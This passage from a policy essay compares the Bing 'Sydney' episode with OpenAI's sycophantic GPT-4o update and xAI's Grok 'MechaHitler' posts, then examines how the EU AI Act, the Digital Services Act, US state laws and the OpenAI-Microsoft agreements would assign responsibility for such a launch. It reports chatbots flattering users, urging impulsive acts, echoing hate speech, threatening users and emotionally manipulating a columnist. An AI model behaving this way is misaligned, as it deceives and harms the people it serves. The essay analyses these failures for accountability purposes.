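Others think the split was incidental, and that haste and weak testing are enough to produce behavior like Sydney's. If so, companies that control the whole system should sometimes fail in a similar way, and at least two have.

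OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

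GPT‑4o's flattery came from its training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to those already used in the model's reinforcement learning. The update also included changes to the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

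Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it decided to trust the users who had liked the update. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered malicious users trying to do harm, and the same narrow focus had been the main gap in Microsoft's testing of Bing two years earlier. OpenAI had researchers studying how models mirror people, but their work was not yet part of the checks before a release. Its staff had seen the same tendency in the early GPT-4, so for more than two years one company had both the knowledge and the power to act on it. A related fault still reached ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

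In its February 2023 post, OpenAI warned that too much customisation could lead to "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". The sycophantic AI that later appeared was the default version, which nobody had customised.

The second case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on X, the social network Musk also controls. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and published an explanation, much of which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

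xAI removed parts of the instructions, compared the results, and identified three lines as the main causes. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who were politically correct. The others were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

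Bing's prompt, like Grok's, asked for engaging replies, and Microsoft, like xAI, complained that its model copied the user's tone. These similarities don't show that Bing's prompt caused Sydney, since the two models were different and Grok's instructions were much more provocative. But xAI's method could show how much Bing's prompt contributed. Microsoft could have used it in February 2023, but if it did, it has not published the result.

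xAI's account also has gaps. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from an instruction added over the preceding weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the Tuesday. The wording differs from the three lines xAI blamed, and the weekend was before the update on Monday night. There may have been two changes, or xAI may have simplified the story.

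In its statement, quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Widder and Nafus describe this kind of distinction, in which one part of a system is blamed and the rest is cleared, although here the same company was responsible for both. xAI's claim is also probably too strong, because a model with firmer training might have refused to praise Hitler even when given the same instructions.

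### How far the comparison goes

The two cases show that a chatbot can go badly wrong even when the same company makes and releases it. They also show that people inside a single company can know about a problem but lack the power to act on it. The testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o did not make the final decision. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for the ways accountability for AI fails, treats this as a separate problem from the gaps between companies. When several teams or levels of management share responsibility, it is hard to identify anyone who has to answer for the result.

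The cases cannot show that divided control did no harm at Bing, because it may cause some failures even though others happen without it. They were also selected because they went wrong, so they cannot show whether divided control makes failure more likely. That would require comparing all the chatbots released by single companies with all those built by two companies together, including the many that caused no trouble. Nobody has published such a count for these products. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still little empirical documentation of the relationships between companies in AI supply chains.

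The faults differ too. GPT-4o agreed with people too much, whereas Sydney quarrelled with them. xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to a few lines of instructions, while the cause of Sydney's behaviour is still disputed.

A closer comparison is OpenAI's own release of GPT-4 in March 2023, five weeks after Bing Chat. It came from the same early model, but one company controlled it, and it did not become known for threatening its users. This supports the view that the division of control was to blame. But OpenAI's version had also had more training, and Microsoft could have waited for that training without any change in who controlled what, so haste explains the difference at least as well.

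The advantage of single control is clearer after something goes wrong. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night and replace the model the next day. Microsoft could change Bing Chat's prompt and limit chats, but it had no better-behaved version of the model ready to replace it. Microsoft could still have closed the preview in a day, as xAI switched off Grok's replies, so the division of control does not explain why ten days passed before the first cap on chats.

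Having one company in control also made it easier to explain what went wrong. In 2025, OpenAI described the reward signal it had added and the advice it had overridden, and xAI quoted the instructions it blamed. Both chose what to disclose, and xAI's account may be incomplete, but neither could leave part of the explanation to a partner. In February 2023, Microsoft discussed chat length and tone, and OpenAI discussed ChatGPT. They had an obvious reason to say little about the model before OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, but neither has since published how the model that Bing's first users used was trained.

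## Would the rules and agreements of 2026 make clear who answers for such a launch?

The rules and agreements of 2026 would make this only partly clear. If the two companies launched the same product today, European law would make OpenAI answer for the model and Microsoft for the service, and regulators could demand internal documents from both. But lawmakers wrote most of the new rules with weapons, cyberattacks and election interference in mind, and few of them clearly apply to a chatbot that quarrels with its users. American state laws on advanced AI would probably not have covered the launch.

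The example below moves the February 2023 launch to October 2026 and keeps everything else the same, including who did what. The move is necessary because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules.

### Which company would be the provider

The EU's AI Act separates the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, from the downstream provider, which offers an AI system built on that model. For Bing Chat, OpenAI would most likely be the model provider and Microsoft the downstream provider.

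Microsoft's branding makes the first role slightly less obvious. The European Commission (2025), which enforces the rules on models, repeats the Act's definition of a provider in its July 2025 guidelines. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Microsoft launched the model inside its own product and did not call it GPT-4. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company that made the model remains its provider unless it has excluded use in the EU. Nobody has reported that OpenAI did so, and the preview reached the EU, since Marvin von Hagen used it as a student in Germany.

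A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available on the EU market, even free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this can happen through another product that contains the model. OpenAI's duties would therefore have started by the launch of Bing Chat, five weeks before its own release of GPT-4. OpenAI would have had a legal as well as a reputational reason to care about Microsoft's launch date. The earlier trial in India would not have counted, because the definition covers only the EU market.

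| Step, with its original date | What OpenAI would owe under the AI Act | What Microsoft would owe under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining ended, August 2022 | An estimate of the computing needed; notice to the Commission if it passes the threshold for systemic risk | Nothing |
| Sharing the model, summer 2022 | Documentation for a company that intends to build on the model | Nothing |
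| Tuning, autumn 2022 | Records of its own training and testing | Nothing, unless its tuning is very large |
| Launch, 7 February 2023 | A copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and continuing work on systemic risks | Telling users that they are talking to an AI |
| Hostile replies, from 12 February 2023 | A report to the Commission's AI Office, if they count as a serious incident | No clear duty |

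The first row would have made the biggest difference to timing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). OpenAI has not published GPT-4's total, but outside estimates put it at about twice that threshold. A model can also qualify by matching the most advanced models at the time, as GPT-4 surely did. The Commission expects a company to estimate the computing before training starts, and to notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission would therefore have known about GPT-4 long before Bing's first users tried it, though not necessarily about Microsoft's plans for it.

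OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4 posed no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept a company's existing or planned safeguards as grounds for that claim.

### What OpenAI would have to tell Microsoft

Today, OpenAI would have to give Microsoft written information about the model, even if no one asked for it. The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the official text as amended to July 2026, requires a model provider to give integrators documentation that lets them have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

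The tendency to mirror users, which OpenAI's staff had noticed in the early GPT-4, is a limitation for anyone building a chatbot. But the minimum contents do not include it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists items such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size and training data, with none for test results or known misbehaviour. A cautious provider would describe the mirroring under the general duty, while one that wanted to disclose as little as possible could fill in every item without mentioning the mirroring. The provider may also protect its trade secrets.

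Test results do appear in a second set of documents, which the provider must keep and give to the AI Office on request. On a narrow reading of the law, the AI Office could therefore learn more about how the early GPT-4 behaved in testing than Microsoft, the company about to offer it to the public.

For Bing Chat, the documents would have been more useful after the launch than before it. Microsoft had tested the raw model itself, so it did not need them to find the faults. After the launch, investigators would have had a dated record of what OpenAI had disclosed, and the argument over OpenAI's reported warning would be much easier to settle. The public might still not have seen the record, because the Act requires the authorities to keep such documents confidential. Microsoft would also have remained free to read the warning and launch anyway.

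### The one-third test and Microsoft's tuning

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a model provider, with its own duties. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission counts fine-tuning as a modification, but makes the modifier a provider only if it leads to a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator the Commission uses is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

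Microsoft's tuning would have used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. If it was as small, relative to pretraining, as OpenAI's tuning of InstructGPT (under 2%), Microsoft would have needed about seventeen times as much compute to reach the threshold. For models with systemic risk, a company that cannot know the original figure may instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Microsoft would very probably have been below that as well.

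Another law firm, Slaughter and May, describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, so a smaller modification might still count if it clearly changed the model's risks. The Commission's FAQ is stricter and mentions only the amount of computing. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling.

The main difficulty is that the amount of computing used to tune a chatbot is a poor guide to how much its character changes. If Mikhail Parakhin's team gave Sydney its edgy personality by fine-tuning, a few thousand sample conversations might have been enough, using far less than a third of the computing that trained the original model.

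The documentation required would therefore depend on who tuned the Bing model, which remains unresolved. The Commission treats all later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's life, so OpenAI would have to document any tuning it did or commissioned. If Microsoft did the tuning for its own purposes, and used less than a third of the original model's training compute, neither company would have to give the AI Office a record of it as a change to the model, though outsiders have wanted such a record since 2023.

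The Commission set the threshold so high because it reasonably wants small firms to be able to adapt models without taking on the paperwork of a company like OpenAI. A modifier that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, though for a model with systemic risk it must also meet all the duties on systemic risk. But Microsoft was not a small firm, and it was releasing the result to a million people. A test that also considered the number of users would have covered Microsoft's tuning without burdening a start-up.

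### Whether any duty would cover threats and declarations of love

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Whether these duties would have caught Sydney's behaviour depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU market and spread at scale. Insulting a user over the release date of *Avatar* does not meet that definition.

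Manipulation comes closer to fitting the Sydney episode. OpenAI lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks it assesses to meet its legal obligations, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk in terms of "severe harm", and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary account, puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage from one incident. Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot was unpleasant, but it would not have met that threshold.

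The Act's definition of a serious incident is also hard to meet. It includes a death, serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. No account from February 2023 describes a death or an injury. A false accusation of murder, like the one the chatbot made against Matt O'Brien, might arguably breach somebody's rights.

The rest of the Act does not help much. Its strictest rules for AI systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, which do not include general search chatbots. The Act also bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The chatbot failed to turn Roose against his marriage, and a regulator would struggle to show that significant harm was likely.

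The Commission's powers are much stronger than its grounds for using them in a case like this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce every duty on model providers. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Most fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the provider is OpenAI, so the Commission could ask how much human-feedback training the model had received before it left OpenAI.

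### Bing as a regulated search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act fits the episode better, because it regulates the service rather than the model. It puts extra duties on search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under this law, Microsoft answers for Bing no matter who made the model inside it. The Commission designated Bing as one of these search engines in April 2023, two months after the chatbot's launch, so the duties did not yet apply to Bing when Sydney appeared.

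Articles 34 and 35 require Microsoft to assess the systemic risks of its service and take steps to reduce them. It must do so every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. If Microsoft added such a chatbot to Bing today, it would very likely have to complete an assessment before launch, and emotional manipulation of users would be a natural subject for it.

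The Commission has already used this law on the successor to Bing Chat. On 14 March 2024 it asked Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X about the risks of generative AI. Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024) reports that the companies had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April for the others.

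The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), a press release of 17 May, announced a legally binding request for internal documents and data that Microsoft had left out of its reply. The request concerned Copilot in Bing, the renamed chatbot, and Microsoft's image generator. The Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the Act over invented facts, deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. It gave Microsoft until 27 May and threatened fines of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties for further delay. Such a request is a step in an investigation, not a finding that the company broke the law.

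The Commission sent its demand to Microsoft without first having to work out what OpenAI had contributed. It could also ask for the kind of internal data that Microsoft kept to itself in 2023, such as the rate of hostile replies. But it asked mainly about elections and false information, and did not mention threats or emotional pressure. The law also relies on the company's own assessment. If the staff who planned the tests of Bing Chat had written one, they would probably have missed long personal conversations there too, at least until an auditor or the Commission asked about them.

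### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers only the largest developers of the most capable models, which must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, if outside estimates are right, so launching the 2023 model would not bring OpenAI or Microsoft under the law. A 2026 model of similar standing could well pass the threshold.

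Even then the duties would fall on OpenAI, because Microsoft, as the integrator, would not have trained the model. California does count the computing power used in later fine-tuning towards the total, which leaves some room to argue that a company that tunes another's very large model becomes a developer itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers of frontier models.

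Microsoft trains models of its own, so these laws can still apply to it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to screening any model that falls under the EU, California or New York rules. Microsoft can therefore be a regulated developer for one model and an unregulated integrator for another, and it would have been the latter for Bing Chat.

California's separate law on companion chatbots does put duties on whoever operates the chatbot. But it is aimed at bots that can sustain a relationship across many conversations, and Bing Chat could not remember earlier chats.

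### What the two companies have agreed

OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten their agreement twice in the past year, and neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body that reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft (2025) published the first announcement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft's stake became roughly 27%. Under that agreement, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the model weights and fine-tuning code, until 2032.

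The announcement's only safety condition covers models that OpenAI makes after reaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work. Microsoft's rights now extend to those models "with appropriate safety guardrails". The condition would not have covered an early GPT-4.

In the second announcement, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) said that its licence was now non-exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023 and could more easily refuse its requests. Microsoft is allowed to develop artificial general intelligence alone or with others, so it could also more easily turn to another model.

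Both announcements are short summaries of contracts that the public has not seen. The joint board may still exist, and the full contracts may contain a clause on it. But if a dispute like the one over India arose now, no current public document would show whether the board's approval was required.

The terms on tuning are clearer now. A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the agreement lets the company "go beyond fine-tuning" and customise OpenAI's models for its own needs. If Microsoft did the tuning today, it could hardly claim that it had to use the model as OpenAI supplied it.

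OpenAI has strengthened its own oversight. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety decisions would come before financial ones. According to the OpenAI Foundation, a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board now governs safety practices across OpenAI, including the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has campaigned against the restructuring, expresses doubt about the committee's authority, writing that it "supposedly" has the power to halt the release of a model.

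In the worked example, the committee could have stopped OpenAI from sharing the early GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and kept it in-house until it had more training. Once Microsoft had the weights and a licence, no public term would have let the committee stop Bing Chat. Its members would at least have had a duty to ask about a partner's trial in India.

### Microsoft's rules for models it did not make

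Microsoft's framework for its most advanced models would not have covered Bing Chat either. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), had no clause on tuning another company's model. The February 2026 version adds one, but Microsoft screens a third-party model only if Microsoft's fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This is in effect the Commission's test, including its fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations.

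The new version also tracks "harmful manipulation", a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour strategically and at scale. Microsoft has not yet set risk levels for it, as it has for weapons and cyberattacks. The company says this part of the framework governs models it develops itself, so other safeguards would have to catch a manipulative model from OpenAI.

Microsoft's general policy is the more likely place to find an answer. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published around the beginning of September, describes a rewritten Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that Microsoft's teams must follow. The Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for finished applications that it takes from others. Microsoft counts a product it builds on someone else's model among its own applications, so a new Bing Chat would come under the developer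 chapter. Under its own rules, Microsoft would therefore answer for the chatbot as its maker.

The Standard also includes a Sensitive Interactions Policy, which comes closer to describing Sydney than any other rule of 2026. It covers open-ended conversation, requires techniques to prevent humanlike behaviour and sets limits meant to keep users out of "emotional entanglement". A chatbot that declared its love to a columnist would break the policy, and a team that deliberately made its chatbot edgy, as Parakhin recalled doing, probably would too. The summary does not mention plain hostility, though Microsoft now tracks psychological and social risks as a category, which its filters of February 2023 did not.

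Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, and examined more than 450 sensitive uses more closely. A risk of significant psychological injury is one ground for closer review. These totals do not show how often a reviewer delayed a launch. Microsoft wrote the policy, employs the reviewers and can change the rules at any time, so a user whom the chatbot had threatened could not rely on the policy or the reviews in a complaint.
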